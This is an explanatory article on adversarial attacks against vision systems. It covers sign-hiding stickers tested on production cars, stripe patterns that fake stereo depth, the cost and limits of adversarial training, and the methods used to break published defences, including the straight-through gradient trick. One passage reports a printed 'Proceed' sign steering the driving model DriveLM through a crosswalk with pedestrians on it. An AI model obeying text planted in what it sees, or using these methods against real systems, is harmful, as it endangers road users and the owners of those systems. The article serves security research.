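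Only two of the 30 combinations ever worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, and did so in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests between models. Those earlier rates did not predict well which attacks would work on the cars. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time but hid nothing from these cars, while RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time but reliably hid the stop sign from one of them.

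Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, since an attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 6% of such tests. The 84 failures taken together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to production cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, and they tested one model from each of four of those brands.

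Maps cannot explain the failures, because Wang and colleagues put up their signs temporarily on a roof where no map would show any. They also found no evidence, in manuals or on the manufacturers' websites, that the tested brands combine the camera with other sources when reading signs. They think the most likely cause is a form of memory.

### Odds with a memory

To test for memory, the team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed the place where it had stood. Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

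With such a memory, one correct sighting defeats an attempt to hide a sign, while one false sighting is enough to invent one. Suppose a car has m separate chances to store a sign on its approach, and the attack succeeds at chance j with probability f_j. If the chances are independent,

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

A car has m = d/(vt) chances to detect a sign, where d is the distance over which it can read the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If an attack works half the time at each of five independent chances, it hides a real sign in 3% of approaches, because it must work every time, and causes a false detection in 97%, because it only has to work once.

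An attack's average success across distances can hide how rarely it works at close range. Wang and colleagues tested RP2 with full access to the detector it attacked. It hid the stop sign almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but the calculated rate is 6.6% for a car that remembers earlier detections, because the car would nearly always detect the sign as it approached. The same calculation lowered the rate for FTE from 47.5% to 5.2% and for SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%.

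The calculation can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that invents them. In single frames, hiding succeeded about three times as often as inventing. When memory is included, inventing succeeds in an estimated 87.6% of approaches, nearly twice the rate for hiding. For patterns transferred to other models, the estimates are 64.2% for inventing and 12.4% for hiding.

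Differences between the detectors must account for some of the rooftop results, because memory alone does not explain them. The car on which two attacks worked was one of the three with memory, and all six attacks tried on the only car without it failed. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that manufacturers tune their systems to avoid false alarms, which would make a real sign easier to hide.

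Driving slowly also gave the cars more chances to store the sign. If a sign is readable from 30 metres and takes a second to store, a car has about 13 chances to store it at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 25% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. The real gap is probably smaller, because successive frames are not independent.

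UC Irvine (2025) announced that the study showed attackers can hide signs from some vehicles and make nonexistent ones appear to others. Wang and colleagues tested only sign hiding on the cars, and their figures for nonexistent signs come from research models. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* describes other researchers who fooled production systems with false objects. They projected unmodified images onto the road and nearby objects, or showed them on a billboard for a fraction of a second. An attacker needed to know only how long the image had to stay visible.

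An attack like McAfee's, which makes the system read one speed limit as another, falls between these cases. If each new reading replaces the stored one, the attack only has to work on the last reading before the car passes the sign. If the system keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from the farthest distance, where the sign looks smallest.

The manufacturers probably added memory for convenience rather than to stop attackers. A driver needs to see a stop sign on the display until the car reaches it, and a new speed limit applies only after the car has passed the sign. The memory also protects against attacks that hide signs, but increases exposure to attacks that invent them.

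### Stripes and the distance to an obstacle

Some vehicles and robots also use a pair of cameras to measure distance, and the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a way to disturb that measurement with black and white stripes. Depth estimation of this kind outputs a distance for each point in the image instead of choosing a label as a classifier does, so success rates for altered signs do not apply to it.

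A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearer objects shift more. The distance is Z = fB/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the search for s as choosing the shift at which the two images match best. On a repeating pattern, a shift that is larger or smaller by one whole repeat matches almost equally well.

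Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A car 10 metres ahead appears shifted by 30 pixels between the two images. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels also match, which correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi and working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A driver-assistance system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Fences and other objects with regular patterns can cause the error without an attacker, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they expect no attacks.

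Repeating a pattern is not always enough to fool a system. In *DepthVanish*, a small patch with a plainly repeated pattern was placed 7 metres away, and the system estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. The attack required searching for better spacing. The Florida researchers also found that a small pattern can work if placed strategically, but the university's announcement contains no success rates to compare. The team is due to present the study at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026.

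To defend conventional algorithms, the researchers wrote software that recognises a repeated pattern and stops the system from selecting the wrong match. To defend AI models, they changed how the models respond to repetition. Neither defence relies on training with more examples of stripes. The researchers tested both in simulation and with a real vehicle, but the announcement does not report their effect on ordinary accuracy or any test against an attacker who knows how the defences work.

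### When sensors disagree

Some safeguards can prevent a crash when a car misses or misreads a sign, without making the sign classifier more robust. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign can still sense cross traffic and brake. To cause a crash, the attacker would also have to hide the traffic, which a sticker cannot do. A map could give similar protection against McAfee's tape by flagging an 85 mph limit on a residential street.

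Safeguards can back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. A stereo pair needs both cameras to produce a distance, so the second camera is not an independent check on the first. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested this by scratching only one lens of a commercial stereo camera, and the camera still produced false depth. When *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested camouflaged objects on a full driving-perception system, the wrong distances led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

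Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is a better check on stereo cameras because it does not match patterns between images. But an attacker can use a laser to create false points in lidar data. In Duke University's *WARNING*, the engineer Miroslav Pajic recommends using stereo cameras to catch such points. His doctoral student Spencer Hallyburton adds that nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the two sensors agree, or what to do when they don't.

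When a car's two sensors disagree about whether there is an obstacle, any rule for deciding whether to brake favours some attackers. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can invent one by fooling a single sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree makes it easier to hide a real obstacle, since the attacker again has to fool only one. So even with a second sensor, the manufacturer has to choose between more unnecessary braking and more missed obstacles.

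Newer designs may also make reading a sign less separate from deciding how to drive. Ismail describes experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on models that take in both images and language. Using simulations and a miniature robotic car, the researchers found that a sign with the word "Proceed" could direct a driving model called DriveLM through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The sign failed with black letters on neon green but worked with yellow letters on a darker green.

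## Training an image classifier against one kind of small noise

Makers of surveillance cameras and driver-assistance systems have to defend against patterns whose size and shape the attacker chooses. In the standard benchmark for adversarial training, by contrast, the defender knows in advance exactly which changes the attacker may make. The best classifier on that benchmark still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong.

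The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the scale. This limit is called an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

### Ten attack steps for every update

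In adversarial training, the defender attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent before updating the weights. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps to train their CIFAR-10 network, each moving every pixel value by 2. The defender can't reuse the altered images, because they were made to fool weights that have since changed. One random start per image is enough, since the image gets a new one each time it reappears in training.

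Mądry and colleagues found that training on these images steadily lowered the loss on attacked images. This wasn't guaranteed, because changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst, so an update might lower the loss on one altered image and raise it on another. Danskin's theorem rules this out if the attack finds the true worst case and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds exactly for a real network.

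Later work mostly uses ten attack steps, so each batch needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training needs one. The total computation is a little less than eleven times that of ordinary training, because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count the work in forward passes. An ordinary update takes about three, because the backward pass counts as two. Ten attack steps take about 20. Their training loss also compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images, which brings the total to 27, or nine times the computation of an ordinary update.

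The network also has to be larger than ordinary training requires. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on handwritten digits against the repeated-step attack, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although networks of the same size became accurate with ordinary training. The attack steps add computation only during training, but a larger network needs more computation every time it classifies an image.

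"Free" adversarial training reduces computation by taking the pixel gradients and the weight gradients from the same backward pass, so the attack steps add almost none. In tests on a small network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it reached a robust accuracy of 40.23% at 8/255, compared with 46.95% for ten-step training. At 16/255, free training's accuracy fell to 0% and ten-step training's fell to 22.29%.

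Training on one-step attacks can collapse in the same way, and a defender who checks only clean accuracy won't notice. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on one-step examples at 12/255 labelled 80.23% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Adding strong random noise before the step avoided the collapse and gave 30.17% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 62.56%.

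### From 0% to 73.71%

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for hardened classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where these four failed. The figures below come from the current leaderboard and a copy from late 2020.

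| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019, with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of October 2020, with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between the first hardened network and October 2020, but by only 8 in the next four years. The 2024 network still ranks first. It is a 94-layer WideResNet, a common design for this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues give 267 million parameters for the 70-layer version of the same width and 316 million for the 82-layer version, which suggests about 365 million for this one. Its training used 500 million images, drawn mostly from a pool of 300 million synthetic ones made by three image generators.

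*MeanSparse* (2024) modified this network by adding an operation that blocks small variations in its internal signals. The modified network was 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack later reduced that to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy.

Progress has been slower on harder image sets. The top model on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dates from 2023 and has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy.

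### One training run against one attack

Bartoldson and colleagues found that their adversarial training takes about 7,822 arithmetic operations per parameter per image, or roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for 365 million parameters and 500 million images. A single graphics processor of the kind they use as a yardstick would need about 40 days at its full rated speed. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $2,900, and perhaps two or three times that at realistic speeds. Finding good settings took more computation, since the whole project used 238 training runs and over 10²² operations.

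A 20-step attack on one image takes about 40 forward passes, or 4 × 10¹² operations, which the same processor could do in about a hundredth of a second. The compute used for the training run would be enough to attack about 340 million images this way.

The network labels 93.68% of images correctly when they are unaltered and 73.71% under attack, so AutoAttack succeeds on about one in five of the images that the network would otherwise get right. An attacker who can use any image needs about five attempts, which take well under a second of computing in total. An attacker who needs one particular image is worse off, because if a thorough attack has failed on an image, running it again seldom helps.

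The defender's training compute per classified image also falls with use. After the network has classified 340 million images, it is no more than the compute needed for one attack. Attack and defence therefore both take little compute per image for a small image classifier in heavy use. They could take much more for larger inputs. A standard image from ImageNet, a set of ordinary web photographs, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

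### Counting the lost accuracy

Lost clean accuracy affects every user, so it is harder to spread over many of them. The size of the loss depends on which ordinary classifier is used for comparison. Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust classifiers rarely state what an ordinary classifier would have achieved, so readers can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% reflects a loss of 2 points or 10. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with several ordinary ones. On average, the robust networks were 12.01 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50%, and 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

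The leading networks lose less accuracy. The 2024 record holder is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier, but only about 2 points below wide networks of its general type, which reach 95% to 96% with ordinary training. The second comparison somewhat favours the defence, because the ordinary networks were trained without the record holder's 300 million synthetic images, which might have improved them. Whether some loss is unavoidable is part of a separate dispute over whether more accurate systems are easier to manipulate.

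All 98 of Bunzel's networks date from 2024 or earlier. This may mean progress has stalled, or only that researchers have stopped submitting to an old benchmark.

### How many examples robustness needs

Early hardened networks resisted attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images, although it was about 87% accurate on unaltered test images. They suspected that 50,000 training images were enough for ordinary classification but too few for robust classification, and they proved that robust classification needs more data in a simple mathematical model.

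In the model, an image is a list of d numbers, one per pixel, and belongs to one of two classes. The average image is θ for the first class and −θ for the second, where the entries of θ have a typical size of 1. Each image is its class average plus random noise with standard deviation σ on each pixel, where σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. The noise on a single pixel can therefore be much larger than the signal, but a classifier can add up the evidence from all the pixels.

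An invented example with 10,000 pixels shows the effect. Every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The simplest way to learn is to use the pixel values of one labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier. A new image of the first class then scores about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The score is almost never negative, so one example is enough for near-perfect clean accuracy.

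An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Because the weights came from a single noisy image, they are mostly noise, with an average magnitude of about 4.1. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 10,200, to roughly zero, and the classifier is wrong about half the time.

Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights. With four examples, the noise on each weight falls from 5 to 2.5, and the average magnitude falls to about 2.2. The attack then lowers the score by about 5,400, leaving 4,600 against a standard deviation of about 1,350, which is enough to make the classifier robust. If the images had a million pixels and the noise grew as the model allows, one example would still give high clean accuracy, but the defender would need about 40 to bring the noise on each weight down to 2.5.

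Schmidt and colleagues prove this in general. Averaging n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. They also prove that no learning method of any kind can manage with many fewer:

$$\text{if } n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}, \quad \text{the expected robust error is at least } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{d}\right)$$

This is a limit on information, so a defender with too few examples cannot make up for it with more computing.

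The theorem can't be used to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need, because photographs are not two averages plus noise. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the extra examples are unnecessary in a second model, where every pixel is fully black or fully white. The classifier can first round each pixel to the nearer extreme, which erases small changes. MNIST digits are nearly like this, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave close to the best robustness then known for moderate budgets. A high score on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

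Results on the later leaderboard fit the theory. Of two hardened networks from October 2020 with the same 70-layer design, the one trained with extra images reached 65.87% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the other.

### A ceiling near 90%

If more data and larger networks help, a defender would like to know how far they can go. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs and then extended to larger ones. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images each, from generators of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, the loss L of a network with N parameters, trained on D images, follows

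$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but E stays the same however large the network or dataset. Worse synthetic images raise E and make each extra image less useful.

The formula worked for moderate extrapolation. It indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

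E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, the forecast limit with perfect images and unlimited compute. Reaching 90.46%, the level Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors mentioned above. That is about 700 million times the compute of their best run. An extrapolation this long can easily be wrong by a large factor, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs more efficient methods, since scaling the present ones will not be enough.

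### Images that people also misread

To explain why the ceiling is below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered images and later the originals. They averaged about 64% accuracy on the altered images, 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the altered images correctly.

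The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four people recognised the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely fool people with changes this small. An attacker can apparently fool a network trained to ignore faint noise only with changes that resemble a different object, and some of these fool people too.

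Some of the network's apparent errors are therefore faults in the benchmark. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate for people rises by a similar amount, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between people and the network stays at about 17 points.

The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the estimate for people is weak confirmation, because the estimate for people is uncertain. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network resisted the attack, and it relies on the judgments of three colleagues. The comparison is also uneven because the patterns were made to fool the network. People saw those same patterns, since nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to target them directly.

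*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) suggests that the best networks are further from human vision than the scores indicate. The researchers started from random noise and altered it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They did this many times and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, while real photographs of any one class vary in only 10 to 20.

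If the images that a network classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to one of them. Salvatore and colleagues calculate this for a simplified case, in which the images classified as cats form an ellipsoid in the same 3,072-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. Across 18 real networks, the images accepted as members of a class varied in fewer directions when the network had higher robust accuracy, but even for the most robust networks, the number of directions was far higher than for photographs.

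The correlation is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. Robust networks usually assign only 60% to 70% confidence even to images they label correctly, so a fixed threshold of 90% is stricter for them and may account for part of the difference. The comparison also uses a set of photographs to represent what people recognise as a cat, which leaves out drawings and cartoons. The study gives researchers something besides robust accuracy to measure when they try a new training method, but it does not offer a new ceiling or a new estimate of compute.

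### Finding one bad input, or ruling out all of them

Everything so far concerns current methods. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) asked whether defence is harder than attack whatever the method. They studied networks built from ReLU units, a very common design in which each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Marro and Lombardi prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any alteration within the attacker's budget changes an image's label. A solution is quick to check by running the network on the altered image, but no known method always finds one quickly. For the proof, they build a network that computes a given logical formula, so that fooling the network means finding values that make the formula true, which is a classic hard problem.

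The defender's problem is to decide whether weights exist such that every altered image within the budget keeps its label. Even checking a proposed solution is hard here, because it means showing that the attacker's problem has no answer. This puts training for robustness in a higher class, called Σ₂ᴾ-hard. A computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step would still, according to a widely believed conjecture, have no fast method for it. The result holds even if the defender wants to protect only one image. (A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, so the theorem lets the defender choose only among weights that pass some stated test.)

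If the defender instead checks each image when it arrives, the attacker has the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack system runs an attack on every input and does not certify the classifier's answer if it finds a nearby image with a different label. This check is NP-hard. If it is exact, an attacker cannot succeed with changes no larger than those the system checks. An attacker who can make larger changes must find an altered image that has the wrong label and no differently labelled image near it, which is the harder kind of problem.

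These results describe the worst case, and on their own they predict practice poorly. A few gradient steps fool an ordinary network on essentially every CIFAR-10 image, despite the NP-hardness result. The proofs rely on networks constructed to be difficult, and trained networks may be much easier to attack or to defend. A defender also doesn't need a perfect guarantee. A network that resists 99% of attacks would be extremely useful, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard it is to train one.

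Marro and Lombardi acknowledge the worst-case limitation but think the gap matters anyway. In other fields, problems that require a choice that works against every reply are much harder in practice than those that require only one solution. They also point to the long record of defences that other researchers later broke. That record fits their theorem, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that many of the defences were badly tested.

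Running a 20-step attack on each input at the time of use would multiply the compute for every classification by about 40, including for honest inputs. The check would also fail to approve many of these. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 0%, so at 8/255 the check would approve none of its correct answers. On the best hardened network, it would still fail to approve about a fifth of all test images that the network labels correctly. Counter-Attack therefore works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

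### When a defence pays for itself

Suppose that a defence costs 10 points of clean accuracy and gains 60 points of accuracy on attacked inputs, and that all errors are equally costly. If a share p of inputs is attacked, the defence gains 60p points and loses 10(1 − p). These are equal when p is 10/70, so the defence pays once more than about 14% of inputs are attacked. For a loss of C points and a gain of G, the break-even share is

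$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+G}$$

The break-even share has fallen as defences have improved, according to RobustBench figures. Compared with the ordinary network in the table above, the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.64 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 44.04 under attack, so its break-even share is 14.8%. The 2024 network lost 1.10 points and gained 73.71, which gives a share of 1.5%. Compared with the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.50% on clean images, the 2024 network has a break-even share of 7.3%, if that classifier also scores 0% under attack.

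The attacked share of a spam filter's inputs can easily be that high. About 17% of the messages in Dalvi and colleagues' test data were spam. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, the attacked share is probably close to zero, and a hardened classifier would only make the app worse.

Errors rarely do equal harm, however. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share becomes C/(C + kG). In the invented example, a k of 100 lowers it from 14% to about 0.17%. If only one input in a million is attacked, a successful attack would have to do about 170,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake for the defence to break even. That is conceivable for a weapons scanner, but not for most uses of image classification.

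The formula also treats the share of attacked inputs as fixed, although attackers can respond to the defence. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, a game-theoretic paper by Samsinger and colleagues (2021), includes both sides' costs and lets each side choose whether to act. It concludes that the most important factor in practice may be the maximum number of adversarial examples the defender could face.

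A defence that deters attackers is worth using at a lower attack rate than one that doesn't. Suppose the undefended classifier is right on 95% of clean inputs and 5% of attacked ones, and the defended classifier on 85% and 65%. If a share p of inputs would be attacked without the defence, the undefended classifier's accuracy is 95 − 90p percent. If the defence makes attacks so unprofitable that they stop, the defended classifier's accuracy is 85%, so the defence improves accuracy when p exceeds 11%. If attacks continued at the same rate, p would have to exceed 14%. The defender can no longer observe p once the defence is working.

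## What it costs to break a published defence

Adversarial training is slow, and researchers have proposed hundreds of other defences, some of which only save each image as a JPEG before classifying it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses found more than thirty peer-reviewed defences ineffective. Most of those analyses used adaptive attacks, each tailored to one defence.

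### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust against an attacker with the model's weights, but without a mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the defenders had chosen. The other two, adversarial training and a closely related method, kept their claimed accuracy.

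| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the defenders' own attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes the image's size and pads the edges at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
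| PixelDefend | Swaps the image for a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

All seven broken defences made it hard to compute a useful gradient. The standard attacks therefore failed to find images that could fool the network, although such images still existed.

### How rounding hides the gradient

For example, suppose the defender of the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it, so that 0.43 becomes 0.4 and 0.48 becomes 0.5. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the slope of the score is zero for almost every pixel value. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to move in and never leaves its random starting point, so the defender can truthfully report that a strong white-box attack failed.

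Rounding leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. If the pixel values are evenly spread, shifting every pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight makes about one pixel in ten round to a different value. Each of those 1,000 pixels changes by 0.1 and lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Together they lower it by about 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, the same drop as without rounding.

All the attacker lacks is the direction, and an approximate gradient supplies it. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier behind it, then g(x) stays close to x, so the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

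$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Run the image through the rounding and the classifier, exactly as the defender would, and compute the loss.
2. Trace the gradient back through the classifier as usual, then pass it through the rounding step unchanged, as if that step did nothing.
3. Move the pixels in the direction this gives, pull them back within the budget and repeat.

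For the linear classifier, this recovers the direction of the weights exactly. For a deep network, each gradient is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more iterations. The real defence has to stay in step 1. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

Rounding pixel values works as a defence for MNIST digits, whose pixels are nearly all close to black or white, but photographs have pixels near every rounding threshold.

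Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate kind of rounding. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its creators designed their own attack for the encoded images, and combining the encoding with adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy to 80%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard steps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored 47% in the same study. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust because it had trained against an attack that rarely found its real weaknesses.

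Randomness also hides the gradient, because a gradient computed for one random resizing of an image may be useless for the next. The paper that proposed random resizing as a defence called an attack over many possible resizings "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in ten out of ten trials.

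Defenders can look for several warning signs of a hidden gradient. A one-step attack may do better than a repeated one, or an attack without gradients may do better than one with them. Random noise may find errors that the gradient attack missed, or a much larger perturbation budget may barely raise the attack's success rate. The published results for thermometer encoding already showed one of these signs. Examples transferred from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

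### Thirteen more, after better testing

Defenders had an obvious remedy, which was to design adaptive attacks themselves, and most began to do so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Every one was substantially less accurate under attack than claimed, and most added no robustness.

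Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, but they had picked them to illustrate different strategies, so we can't infer a failure rate for defences in general. They did, however, choose the thirteen before they knew which attacks would work, and they reported all the results.

Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Others had set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have ended with a correctly classified image. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. They also used only known techniques, so they mainly required time from people who could read a defence's code and guess where it would fail.

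Breaking a published defence can take very little work. The *‘adversarial examples’ directory* on gwern.net lists a 2024 paper by Carlini subtitled *Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre*. Sabre is a defence published the same year.

Better standard tools would catch some of these failures, but the tools in common use vary in quality. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al.) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. A defender who tests with a common implementation may therefore unintentionally make the defence look stronger than it is.

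Hidden gradients also keep appearing in new kinds of defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with automated robustness testing, describes the problem in diffusion-based purification, where an image generator tries to clean each input before classification. Evaluations of these defences used incorrect gradients until other researchers supplied software that computes them properly. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same mistake in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a classifier's training images. Simple changes to the attacks let them recover substantially more of the private data.

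The 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST covers attacks on many kinds of AI system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, the report warns that the available mitigations have serious limits and calls on researchers to develop better ones. NIST had already said when it published an earlier edition that developers have no foolproof defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the broken defences and similarly concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees with practical robustness and the ability to scale to large models.

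### Moving second

In adversarial training, the defender chooses the weights first and the attacker responds to them. Publishing a defence sets the same order, because the defender has to commit to a design, release the code and state a budget. Anyone can then study the defence for as long as they like. Athalye and colleagues point out that the attacker has to demonstrate only one way past it, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

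A defender's own tests are a weak substitute for attacks by someone who has seen the defence and wants to break it. Researchers who fail to break their own defence can publish that result, so they have little reason to spend another month trying. Outsiders have limited incentives too. Carlini and colleagues note that academics don't usually consider breaking a single defence a research contribution, so most published breaks come in batches of eight or more. Many defences have probably never faced a determined attacker.

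Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defence gains no robustness by making each attack take ten seconds instead of one. This is a sensible rule for testing claims, but a tenfold increase still matters when comparing costs. It is unlikely to deter many people from attacking small image classifiers, since each attack needs only a fraction of a second of computing.

Outside research, the owner of a spam filter or a camera network can retrain the classifier after seeing an attack, and doesn't have to publish the new design. The record of broken defences is good evidence about claims of robustness, but it overstates an attacker's advantage against a system whose owner keeps changing it.

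### Attackers without the weights

Apruzzese and colleagues raise a broader objection in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They worked with industry and could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects intruders in network traffic, where outsiders have neither the model's weights nor a way to query it, and simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical. On this view, most defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources for little benefit.

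The objection is a strong argument about who needs these defences, but a weaker reason to test them less strictly, because weights can leak. Bill Swearingen's clothing project extracted a working detector from a commercial camera's firmware, and his search does use gradients. Researchers also can't find cases in which an attacker evaded a classifier and nobody noticed.

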